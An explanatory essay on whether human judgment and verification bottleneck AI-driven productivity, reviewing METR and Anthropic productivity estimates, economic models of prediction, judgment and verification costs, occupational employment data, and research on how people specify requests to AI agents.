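Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If analyses become quick to produce, the espresso company's manager might request three versions with different prices instead of spending an afternoon deciding which price to assume. The extra analyses then replace some of her judgment.

In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a figure from the AI company Anthropic to estimate how far such changes can go. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code they merged in May.

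Kwa divides research into code and everything else: thinking, writing, experiments and communication. In the simplest version of the calculation, a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, research output is

*Y* = (code)ᵝ × (everything else)¹⁻ᵝ

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If code output rises *M* times and everything else stays the same, research output rises *M*ᵝ times. For *M* = 8 that is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa calls this the researcher's uplift, and it means that AI is as useful as having the researcher do everything 2.83 times faster.

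Amdahl's law gives a much lower figure for the same numbers. If coding is half the job and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast, and it could never be more than twice as fast however fast coding becomes. The Cobb-Douglas estimate is higher because, in that model, researchers still spend half their time coding, produce eight times as much code, and use the extra code to make up for some of the work that AI hasn't sped up.

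#### Why a strict bottleneck doesn't fit

Now suppose that each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so extra code can't replace other work. If coding took no time, researchers could put all their hours into the other work, but that would only double it. They could then use only twice as much code, whereas Anthropic's code output rose eightfold.

If coding used to take 70 percent of the time, as execution does in the ten-hour job, a strict bottleneck would let code output rise to at most 3.3 times its old level. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least 87.5 percent of the time, which is an extreme split.

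The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and it can fall anywhere between these cases. A value of 0 means that more of one input can't make up for less of another at all, and a value of 1 corresponds to the Cobb-Douglas formula. Kwa calculated what each value would imply, given that code output rose eightfold and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

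| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift their time away from coding, so producing eight times the code requires AI to have made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it substitutes well, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a modest speedup explains the rise.

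This stability arises only because the rise in code happens to be eightfold. By the same formulas, a thirtyfold rise would mean an uplift of 5.5 if the elasticity is 1 but 3.5 if it is 0.5. At 0.5, uplift could not exceed 4 even if coding were instant, while at 1 or above it has no ceiling. The elasticity therefore matters more as AI gets faster, and Anthropic's data barely constrain it beyond ruling out values near zero.

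Kwa thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17 percent of their time coding. But coding time is hard to define when an agent writes the code. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months. The share of time that employee spends coding is high if directing agents and reading their work counts as coding, but it could be very low if that counts as judgment, in which case the elasticity could be below 0.5.

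For the same reason, the calculation doesn't directly test whether judgment is a bottleneck. Kwa's "everything else" includes plenty of execution, such as writing, and the coding half seems to include code review, which is judgment. The eightfold rise is evidence against the idea that all other work combined strictly limits the amount of code.

### How much of the extra code is useful

The estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old, line for line. Anthropic itself thinks the productivity gain is almost certainly less than eightfold, and Kwa considers several reasons why it might be.

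First, AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa builds this into the model, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also write longer code for the same job. In a 2025 trial that Kwa cites, ten open-source developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI, plausibly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4, and uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. But Kwa adds that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat. This is plausible because Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

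Some AI-written code works but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have written the code for either by hand. People may also produce more code than they need because working with agents is fun.

Nate Rush, also at METR, gives these problems more weight. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5 times. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. A strict bottleneck would then be almost plausible again, because it would fit a 2.5-fold rise if researchers used to spend 60 percent of their time coding. Kwa's central estimate, after the caveats, is an uplift of about 2.5. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from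 one number.

Kwa assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which could make the basic estimate too low. If AI made all other work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure still. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it isn't clear what this figure measures. A person whose current tasks would take four times as long without AI may gain far less than someone who does everything four times faster, because AI has changed which tasks they do. The post guesses, with low confidence, that the benefit to staff was equivalent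 to doing everything 1.55 times faster, which is the measure Kwa uses.

Research also has slow steps that aren't human. AI companies need computing power to run experiments, and faster researchers don't create more of it. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that the pace of AI research and development rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55, so an uplift of 2.83 would make the pace 1.77 times as fast.

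### What happened when METR timed developers

METR itself ran the 2025 trial that Kwa cites. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The size of the slowdown depends on the kind of average used. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI added 19 percent to the time for a typical task but 24 percent to total hours, because times with AI varied more. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

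These results are now out of date. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 percent for the ten original developers who took part again and 4 percent for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference or slowed people down.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were often missing. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some developers worked on something else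 while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger than the trial found.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for larger effects within the data. AI cut time by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. This gives some support to METR's suspicion, since developers were most likely to hold back tasks of this kind. But it can't show how much AI would have changed the time spent on the tasks they never submitted.

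An 18 percent cut in time is a speedup of 1.2, far below Kwa's 2.5, but both figures could be right. The trial covered developers working on their own open-source projects in late 2025, while Kwa's estimate is for a company with early access to its own best models half a year later. The trial also measured time per task, and Kwa tried to estimate the value of everything a researcher does.

### Time, output and value

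AI can speed up a week's work far more than it raises the value of that work, as an example from METR shows. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI, and it would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so AI made the academic 3.9 times faster. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that website. If it is only a little more useful than whatever the academic would otherwise have done in those four hours, AI has hardly changed the value of the week's work.

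Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers how AI affected their speed and the value they produced. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI. METR asked about the increase in value in three different ways, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. It also used one of those wordings to ask about other years, and the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

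People's estimates of their own gains are suspect, given how wrong the developers METR studied in 2025 were about theirs. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may well be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who know the earlier results best, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also checked two respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains and had public work to examine, and found that both had overstated their gains.

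Measured time can also mislead, because people can save time by no longer checking the work. Lijo analyzes an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, on a task that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with AI and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The second group saved 11.5 minutes each, or 30 percent, but made 24.5 more errors per hundred attempts, so AI saved time overall only if fixing an error took less than 47 minutes (11.5/0.245).

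A judgment bottleneck would produce a gap between speed and value like the one in METR's survey. If people can't choose and check well enough to use all the extra output, value grows more slowly than volume. But the gap could also appear without a bottleneck. People with limited time tend to do their most valuable tasks first, so the tasks that AI adds would be worth less. METR had expected this effect to produce a larger gap than the survey found.

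## Economic models in which judgment is scarce

Amdahl's law takes the human share of a job as given. Economists have also asked how much judgment people would choose to apply as AI improves, and how valuable additional judgment would be. Judgment can be scarce in this sense without being a bottleneck. If better AI raises the value of good judgment, people who have it can charge more, but output may still keep growing.

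### When a forecast makes thinking worthwhile

In the 2018 model by Agrawal and colleagues, AI supplies the forecasts and people work out the payoffs, which takes thought and delays the decision.

Suppose the owners of the espresso company can stay out of Poland and earn a certain 600,000 euros by spending the money at home. Entering will bring them either 1 million euros or nothing. The outcome may depend on whether a large rival also enters, which is as likely as not. The owners haven't yet worked out what entry would be worth with or without the rival, so they consider a million and nothing equally likely either way. Entry is then worth 500,000 euros on average, so without further thought they stay out.

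If the owners have an AI forecast of what the rival will do, they need to think about only one case. Half the time they find that entry is worth a million euros, and otherwise they stay out, so on average they make 800,000 euros before counting the cost of the delay. Without a forecast, the most careful approach is to think about both cases and enter only if entry pays in both. The owners then make 700,000 euros on average and may have to wait twice as long. They can also think about one case and gamble on the other.

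The value of the forecast depends on how fast the owners think. The table shows their average earnings, in thousands of euros, when they choose the best approach available to them.

| Share of value left after thinking about one case | Without forecast | With forecast | Value of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 80% | 600 | 640 | 40 |
| 92% | 621 | 736 | 115 |
| 100% | 700 | 800 | 100 |

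The slowest owners gain nothing from the forecast, because they would do better to stay out than to wait for their own conclusions. As owners get faster, the forecast becomes more valuable to them, so forecasts and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. Above about 94 percent, forecasts and judgment become substitutes, because owners who think that fast would have considered both cases anyway and the forecast helps them less.

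Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result by saying that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Their proof instead requires that judgment isn't too quick. In this example, both conditions hold between 75 and 94 percent.

At 80 percent, the owners don't think about Poland until they have a forecast. Better AI can therefore create demand for judgment where people used to rely on a default.

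Most decisions involve more than two cases, and AI can forecast only some of them. When it learns to forecast another case, thinking about what to do in that case may be worthwhile. Once people know what to do, they can program a machine to do it and no longer have to think about that case. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines would handle the most common cases, where people already know the right action, and the rarest, where nobody can do better than a default. People would judge the cases in between. Others could then study those decisions and program that judgment too, so the model does not determine whether people end up judging more or less.

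In the basic model, every decision requires new thought, even if it closely resembles the last one. This assumption probably overstates how much thought a company needs for its fortieth market analysis.

### Spotting the next improvement

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) develops Steve Jobs's metaphor for the computer into a model of someone who improves a piece of work step by step. The model divides judgment into *opportunity judgment*, the ability to spot the next improvement, and *payoff judgment*, the ability to know which action fits a given state of the world.

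Let *g* be the probability that a worker spots an improvement. Making it brings a benefit of *M*, after subtracting the cost of the effort, and the worker then looks for another. When nothing more comes to mind, the work is finished. If *V* is the expected value of the whole process, then

*V* = *g* × (*M* + *V*)

because with probability *g* the worker gains *M* and is back where they started. Solving for *V* gives

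*V* = *gM* / (1 − *g*)

A worker with *g* = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with *g* = 0.9 makes nine. If a tool doubles *M* from 1 to 2, the first worker's total rises by 1, from 1 to 2, while the second worker's rises by 9, from 9 to 18.

In this model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool but doesn't limit what the tool can achieve. The weaker worker's output doubles too, and it would keep rising in proportion to *M* however good the tool became. This differs from Amdahl's law because spotting an improvement takes no time here. In the ten-hour job, by contrast, the manager spends three hours on judgment, and no execution tool can shorten that time.

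A small improvement in judgment can add as much value as a large improvement in tools. Raising *g* from 0.9 to about 0.95 doubles the value of the work, as does doubling *M*.

Agrawal and colleagues keep *g* the same when a worker adopts the tool. That assumption suits drafting software better than a language model, which can read the market analysis and point out that it leaves out servicing costs. If AI suggestions raised the weaker worker's *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 and left the stronger worker's unchanged, the stronger worker would produce 2.25 times as much as the weaker one at the same *M*, instead of nine times as much. Agrawal and colleagues say that generative AI supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment, but in their main results they treat both as the worker's own.

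### Knowing what to do with a result

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, an AI that diagnoses a disease accurately is of little use to a physician who can't tell which treatment suits it. Payoff judgment, which here means knowing which treatment to choose, therefore complements the tool.

Good payoff judgment need not always complement a better tool, because people put in less effort when they have one. The tool raises the chance of success for any given amount of effort, but the drop in effort lowers it. People with good payoff judgment gain more from the tool than others do if success becomes more likely overall, and less if it becomes less likely.

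In one version of the model, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose one worker knows what to do with a successful result 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time. With simple numbers for the other quantities, each improvement is worth 0.81 to the first worker and 0.25 to the second, after subtracting effort. A tool that can replace 0.2 units of effort raises both values by 0.2, to 1.01 and 0.45, because both workers use it to work less and succeed as often as before.

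Effort can fall further than that. The recruiters stopped paying attention when they had a better AI, an example of how a good tool can make a person's own knowledge count for less.

### Who gains from the tool

A tool that does the executing helps workers who are bad at execution the most. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use to study pay, someone with half the skill gets twice the boost. The tool therefore narrows pay differences that come from execution skill and widens those that come from opportunity judgment. Agrawal and colleagues predict that inequality will first fall and later rise as tools improve.

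The initial fall in pay inequality happens only if differences in skill are large enough relative to differences in judgment. Suppose that pay without the tool equals *s* times a multiplier, where *s* is skill and the multiplier reflects how many improvements the worker spots. With the tool, pay equals (*s* + 0.25/*s*) times the multiplier. Half of the workers have a skill of 1 and half have 0.5, and within each group, half have a multiplier of 1 and half have 1.5. The tool then reduces the variance of pay, a measure of its spread, from 0.137 to 0.104. If the higher multiplier is 2 instead of 1.5, the tool raises the variance from 0.30 to 0.36.

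Much of the evidence that Agrawal and colleagues review fits the early, equalising phase. AI helped less experienced call-centre staff and software developers more than experienced ones. Exceptions include a trial in Kenya in which AI business advice did not help the weakest businesses. In another experiment, researchers gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters mainly became clearer, while stronger ones became more credible and better at refuting arguments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI replaced skill at execution for the weaker debaters and complemented judgment for the stronger ones.

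These findings hardly test the model, because it is consistent with inequality falling, rising, or doing one and then the other. A test would have to measure the two kinds of judgment separately from skill, and Agrawal and colleagues found little research that tries to. The debating scores come closest, but someone has to decide afterwards to count clarity as execution and refutation as judgment.

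### Why better tools might delay automation

A company could also remove people from the process altogether. Agrawal and colleagues argue that it would then have to specify the machine's judgment in advance, and that such a machine would miss some improvements an adaptable person would spot. They call this difference a flexibility gap.

Missed improvements add up quickly. If a person spots the next improvement 90 percent of the time and a machine is a tenth less likely to do so, the machine's *g* is 0.81, and it makes about 4.3 improvements on average, compared with the person's nine. To match the person, the machine has to gain 2.1 times as much from each improvement. If the person's *g* is 0.5 and the machine's is still a tenth lower, it has to gain 1.2 times as much. Automation is therefore most attractive where there are few improvements to notice.

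Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better AI tools could make companies less likely to automate completely, because the tools make people more productive and so raise the standard that full automation has to meet. This holds only if the flexibility gap stays the same as the tools improve. An agent that finds a cost missing from its own draft and rewrites the section isn't following judgment that somebody spelled out beforehand, and the gap shrinks as agents get better at this.

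### What people can afford to check

Catalini and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They treat the flexibility gap as one that shrinks as people's decisions become training data for machines. In their view, the lasting constraint is the time people need for checking. For example, a manager who can recognise a good memo may not have time to read memos from a hundred agents.

Their model compares two costs for every task:

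- Cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × knowledge)
- Cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

In the first formula, *H* is the amount of information the task involves, *K* is computing power, and knowledge includes public knowledge and a company's own data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. In the second, *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the feedback delay and *S* is the checker's experience. An experienced person can often tell how something will turn out without waiting for the result. But experts charge more, and if a checker with twice the experience charges three times as much, verification becomes 50 percent more expensive.

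Suppose a checker earns 80,000 euros a year and has an experience score of 4. If the company has to wait two years to learn whether the advice to enter Poland was right, verifying the advice costs 40,000 euros (80,000 × 2 / 4). If a trial with ten cafés gives an answer in three months, verifying the advice costs 5,000 euros.

Few managers would spend 40,000 euros' worth of time reading a memo. Catalini and colleagues explain that the formula counts the delay itself as a cost because the checker remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. This makes sense for advice that can be judged only by its outcome, but less sense for an error like a wrong café count, which an analyst can find in ten minutes no matter how long the company waits for its profits.

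A company automates a task when AI is cheaper than a person, and it can afford to verify the task when the cost is below the most it would pay for checking. Catalini and colleagues use these two conditions to divide work into four zones. For the espresso company, they might look like this:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: matching figures to their sources | Runaway risk zone: advising whether to enter Poland |
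| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a café's espresso machine | Pure tacit zone: winning a distributor's trust |

The *verifiable share* is the proportion of all tasks that fall in the safe industrial zone. In the runaway risk zone, a company can gain by using AI without checking its output, because the company saves on wages immediately and other people may bear some of the losses later.

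The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose people can afford to verify 50 out of 100 tasks, however many AI can do. If the number AI can do cheaply rises from 60 to 80, the gap grows from 10 to 30 percentage points.

| Tasks AI does cheaply | Of these, affordable to verify | Of these, too costly to verify | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
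| 60 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, 30 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, but the gap is only 10 because it subtracts the 20 tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the number of tasks in the risk zone is what matters.

The number of tasks that a company can both delegate and check also rises in the table, from 30 to 50. In this model, better AI reduces that number only if people also become worse at checking. Catalini and colleagues expect people's checking to get worse as juniors lose the practice that used to train them.

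### Does verification cap output?

Catalini and colleagues write that human verification strictly caps the value that AI can create, but their production equation has no such cap. The equation combines labour that machines can measure with labour that they can't, using the Cobb-Douglas formula. If both kinds have equal weight and agents do nearly all of the measurable work, four times as much verified agent work doubles the total effective labour, even if people spend no more time steering or checking.

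In the model, the cost of verification determines which kinds of task agents can do safely, but not how many times they can do each one. Once the company can afford to verify café counts, it can order a million of them under the model's equations. The argument for the model includes the manager facing a hundred agents' memos, but this part of the mathematics does not.

What could stop growth is damage from unchecked work, which Catalini and colleagues calculate as

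damage = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of agent work

Alignment measures how closely agents pursue what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of agent work, alignment of 0.9 and a verifiable share of 0.4, the damage is 60 units (0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000). Damage grows in proportion to agent work, while effective labour grows more slowly. If alignment and the verifiable share don't improve, the damage can eventually outweigh the benefit of adding more agents. The model therefore supports a warning about careless use of AI better than a fixed limit on useful output.

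### How much of the scarcity is built in

Part of the scarcity follows from how Catalini and colleagues define human verification, which is whatever machines can't yet measure. When a programmer turns a check into an automatic test, the check counts as execution from then on. Automation can therefore make the category of human verification smaller but can never take it over.

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of checking a month and software takes over 90 of them. The remaining ten hours still count as scarce human verification, just as all 100 did before, but the company now waits for a tenth as much of it. The bottleneck depends on how many hours are left and whether they increase with output, neither of which can be determined from the definition.

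The widening gap is also partly due to how Catalini and colleagues set up their formulas. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify. If it did, verifying would get cheaper too, and whether the gap widened would depend on which cost fell faster.

AI could plausibly improve two of the three quantities in that formula. Monitoring tools and simulations can reveal failures sooner, which shortens the feedback delay. Simulated practice can give people experience faster than real cases do. Catalini and colleagues recommend both. They also consider letting AI do the verifying, at a cost that falls as computing power improves, though shared blind spots would remain a problem.

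These improvements can be useful even if agents improve faster. Suppose advice costs 40,000 euros to verify and the company will pay up to 10,000. In the model, verification becomes affordable once AI cuts the feedback delay to less than a quarter of its former length, however fast the cost of producing the advice is falling. Stricter liability could also bring more tasks into the safe zone by making companies willing to pay more for checking.

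Catalini and colleagues derive their results from the assumed shapes of the cost curves, not from measured feedback delays or rates at which people gain experience. Their model shows how a gap could widen, but data would be needed to determine how far these effects would go and whether the gap is widening in accounting, medicine or software.

### Jobs that produce and jobs that judge

If AI takes over execution while people keep some of the evaluation, jobs that consist mostly of execution should shrink more. In Gan's example, people must still do half of all evaluation, and AI reduces the human labour needed for execution by 10 percent. A job in which 60 percent of the tasks are execution then needs 7.5 percent less labour in total, while one with 40 percent needs 5.7 percent less.

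A language model had rated each O*NET task statement from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution, without seeing the job title. To test the prediction, Gan averaged these ratings for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight. Insurance underwriters scored 30, accountants 43, mathematicians 73 and oral surgeons 81.

The surgeons' score shows that execution can be difficult work. An operation counts as execution because the surgeon is producing a result. Evaluation can also be routine, as when someone checks a form against a fixed list.

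The language model's scores are a reasonable summary of what people think, although the four people who scored a sample of the statements differed from one another by 24 points on average. Gan compared each person's scores with the average of the other three, and in all four cases the model's scores agreed better with that average than the person's did.

#### Slower growth, but no break

Gan followed 323 groups of white-collar occupations and found that those with higher execution scores have grown more slowly since at least 2012.

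| Period | Slower growth per year for each 10 extra points of execution |
|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 0.9 percentage points |
| 2016–2019 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 2019–2022 | 1.0 percentage points |
| 2022–2025 | 1.4 percentage points |

The pattern began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Gan detects no break afterwards. But the test could have missed one, because it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 0.9 percentage points a year, which is nearly as large as the differences themselves.

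Most of the pattern comes from comparing very different fields. After controlling for what AI can do, how routine the work is and how sensitive its industries are to interest rates, Gan found that occupations with 10 more points of execution grew about 7 percent less in total between 2019 and 2025. Among occupations in the same broad family, such as management or healthcare, the difference fell to about 1.4 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Growing demand for healthcare and shrinking demand for office support could produce the overall pattern even if AI had no effect.

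Gan also compared the same occupation across industries that had used AI to different degrees in 2017. By one measure, execution-heavy jobs grew more slowly between 2022 and 2025 in industries where more firms had used AI. But the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though too uncertain to rule out chance, and the effect disappeared over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Industries with more AI also used more specialised software, and when Gan included both in the analysis, the software accounted for the slower growth.

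Data on recent AI use are more suggestive. Occupations with a lot of execution and heavy use of Anthropic's Claude shrank by an average of 4.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, while those low in both grew by 6.9 percent. But Gan couldn't establish that the combination was worse than the two separate effects added together. The usage data also begin in December 2024, so changes in employment could have affected Claude use as well as the reverse.

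#### What employment can't reveal

Average pay grew about 1 percent more between 2019 and 2025 for each 10 extra points of execution in an occupation. If employers simply wanted less execution, pay in execution-heavy jobs should have grown more slowly too. The lowest-paid workers may have left first, which would raise the average without anyone getting a rise. Gan can't check this because the data give averages for occupations and don't follow individual workers.

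O*NET's existing ratings of occupations for activities such as inspecting, monitoring and judging quality predict employment growth better than Gan's new score, which adds little to them as a predictor. The score's main advantage is that researchers can use it to compare execution with AI's abilities task by task.

Even a sharp break after 2022 wouldn't have shown that judgment limits output. Employers might hire more evaluators because evaluation is delaying their work, or because the law requires a licensed person to sign. If they hired enough, the bottleneck would disappear even though the number of evaluators had risen. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much work is waiting for evaluation and how much time people have to do it, and Gan's occupation data contain neither.

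## Specifying what is wanted

Someone has to specify what an agent should do before anyone can evaluate its work. When the agent needs only minutes, writing the request can take longer than carrying it out, and a bad request can make all of the work useless. The evidence on this step comes mainly from experiments and records of people using AI.

### From an aim to an instruction

The espresso company's owners begin with the aim of selling more abroad. An agent can't do much with that. To get a useful memo, the manager has to supply a goal, the constraints on reaching it, context an outsider wouldn't know, and a test of success.

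| Part of the request | What the manager might write | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help us decide whether to open a warehouse in Poland next spring. | The agent writes a survey of Polish coffee drinking that doesn't help with any decision. |
| Constraints | We can spend 300,000 euros at most. | The agent recommends buying a Polish competitor. |
| Context | We left Slovakia because repairs took weeks. | The agent assumes that cafés can post broken machines back to the factory. |
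| Test of success | Show whether 200 sales a year would cover our costs, with a source for every figure. | The agent stops when it has ten pages that read well. |

Context is probably the easiest part to forget, because the manager has known about Slovakia for years and no longer thinks of it as news. A missing goal is easier to notice. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests whether coding agents ask for clarification, includes requests that describe some data but not what to do with them, so an agent can't write the right program without asking. But if the manager leaves out Slovakia, the agent can still produce a memo that looks finished.

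### What people know and what they find out

The manager could have mentioned Slovakia if someone had asked. But suppose she reads in the memo that Poland would lose money for five years, and finds that she minds the wait more than the loss. She didn't have this preference when she made the request, so if someone had asked her about it then, she might only have guessed.

People often leave out things they know. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which researchers gave participants complete instructions to pass on through a chat interface. The participants passed on every detail only 34 percent of the time.

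For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent. The researchers rewrote a question after reading the agent's answer 203 times, and 176 of the rewritten questions contained new information. Of these, 45 percent added limits on scope, such as a place or period, 37 percent more precise terms, and 33 percent preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. It's unclear how much of this the researchers knew from the start. Someone who adds "since 2020" may have forgotten to include it, while someone who adds a technical term may have learned it from the answer.

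Early questions can probably recover many of the requirements missing from a request. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations between programmers and clients on the freelance site Upwork. When clients revealed requirements missing from their first request, on average 69 percent came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Clients may have thought of some of the rest only after seeing part of the work, but the timing alone can't establish that.

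Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases and changed the requirements in only 5 percent. The second figure may understate how often people change their minds, because it covers only interruptions and so leaves out anyone who does so after seeing the finished result.

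### Better models and better prompts

A better model might reduce the work of specifying because it guesses more of what people want, or increase it because it can use details that a weaker model would ignore. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) compared the two effects in an experiment with 1,893 people in December 2023.

Each participant saw one of 15 pictures and had 25 minutes to recreate it by writing at least ten prompts for an image model. The researchers randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without telling the user. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top fifth. Software measured how closely the images matched the target.

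People using DALL-E 3 without the rewriting got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by a modest 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer. To find out how much the prompts mattered, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. The better model alone accounted for 51 percent of the gain, and changes in how people wrote their prompts accounted for about 49 percent. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

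GPT-4's rewriting of users' prompts erased 58 percent of the gain from DALL-E 3. It often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. Unlike the user, GPT-4 could not see the target picture and had to work from the prompt.

People adapted within 25 minutes by trial and error, and the researchers found no clear difference between skilled and unskilled users in how much this helped. This is some evidence against the claim that human judgment improves slowly (a), at least for the skill of describing something. But the participants were given the goal, so the experiment didn't test whether people get better at deciding which picture they want.

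It also covers only one upgrade, between models that are now old, and the effect on people's effort might reverse with better ones. Jahani and colleagues use a formula in which the quality of the result is

*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *s* is the user's skill, *x* is the user's effort and *e* is about 2.718. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the user does best by stopping at *x* = ln(*θs*/*k*)/(*θs*). Jahani and colleagues write that this effort rises as the model improves. By their own formula, it rises only until the result is about 63 percent of perfect, and then it falls. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, for example, doubling the model's ability from 0.15 to 0.3 raises effort from 2.7 to 3.7 units, but at an ability of 0.9 effort is down to 2.4. Longer prompts for DALL-E 3 are therefore compatible with shorter ones for much better models.

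### Guessing and asking

When a request has gaps, an agent can guess or ask. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models guess, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including giving travel advice. In 41 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 71 percent for format requirements but 23 percent for requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

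The guesses were also unstable. After one update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to make its text easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A company that relies on a model's good guesses can lose them even if its prompts stay the same.

These were models from 2024 and early 2025, but newer agents still have trouble with incomplete requests. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and gave both versions to three agents, one of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When the question lacked its scope or technical terms, the answers usually covered significantly less of what the full question asked for. Removing preferences had less effect. The agents mostly didn't detect that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

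The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking them wouldn't reveal that a report had answered a different question.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents did up to 74 percent better on incomplete requests when they could ask the user questions. Li and colleagues tested newer models on 100 programming jobs adapted from Upwork, each of which had cost the original client at least $4,000. The agent could ask any number of questions before it started programming, but none afterwards. A job counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

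| What the agent had | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

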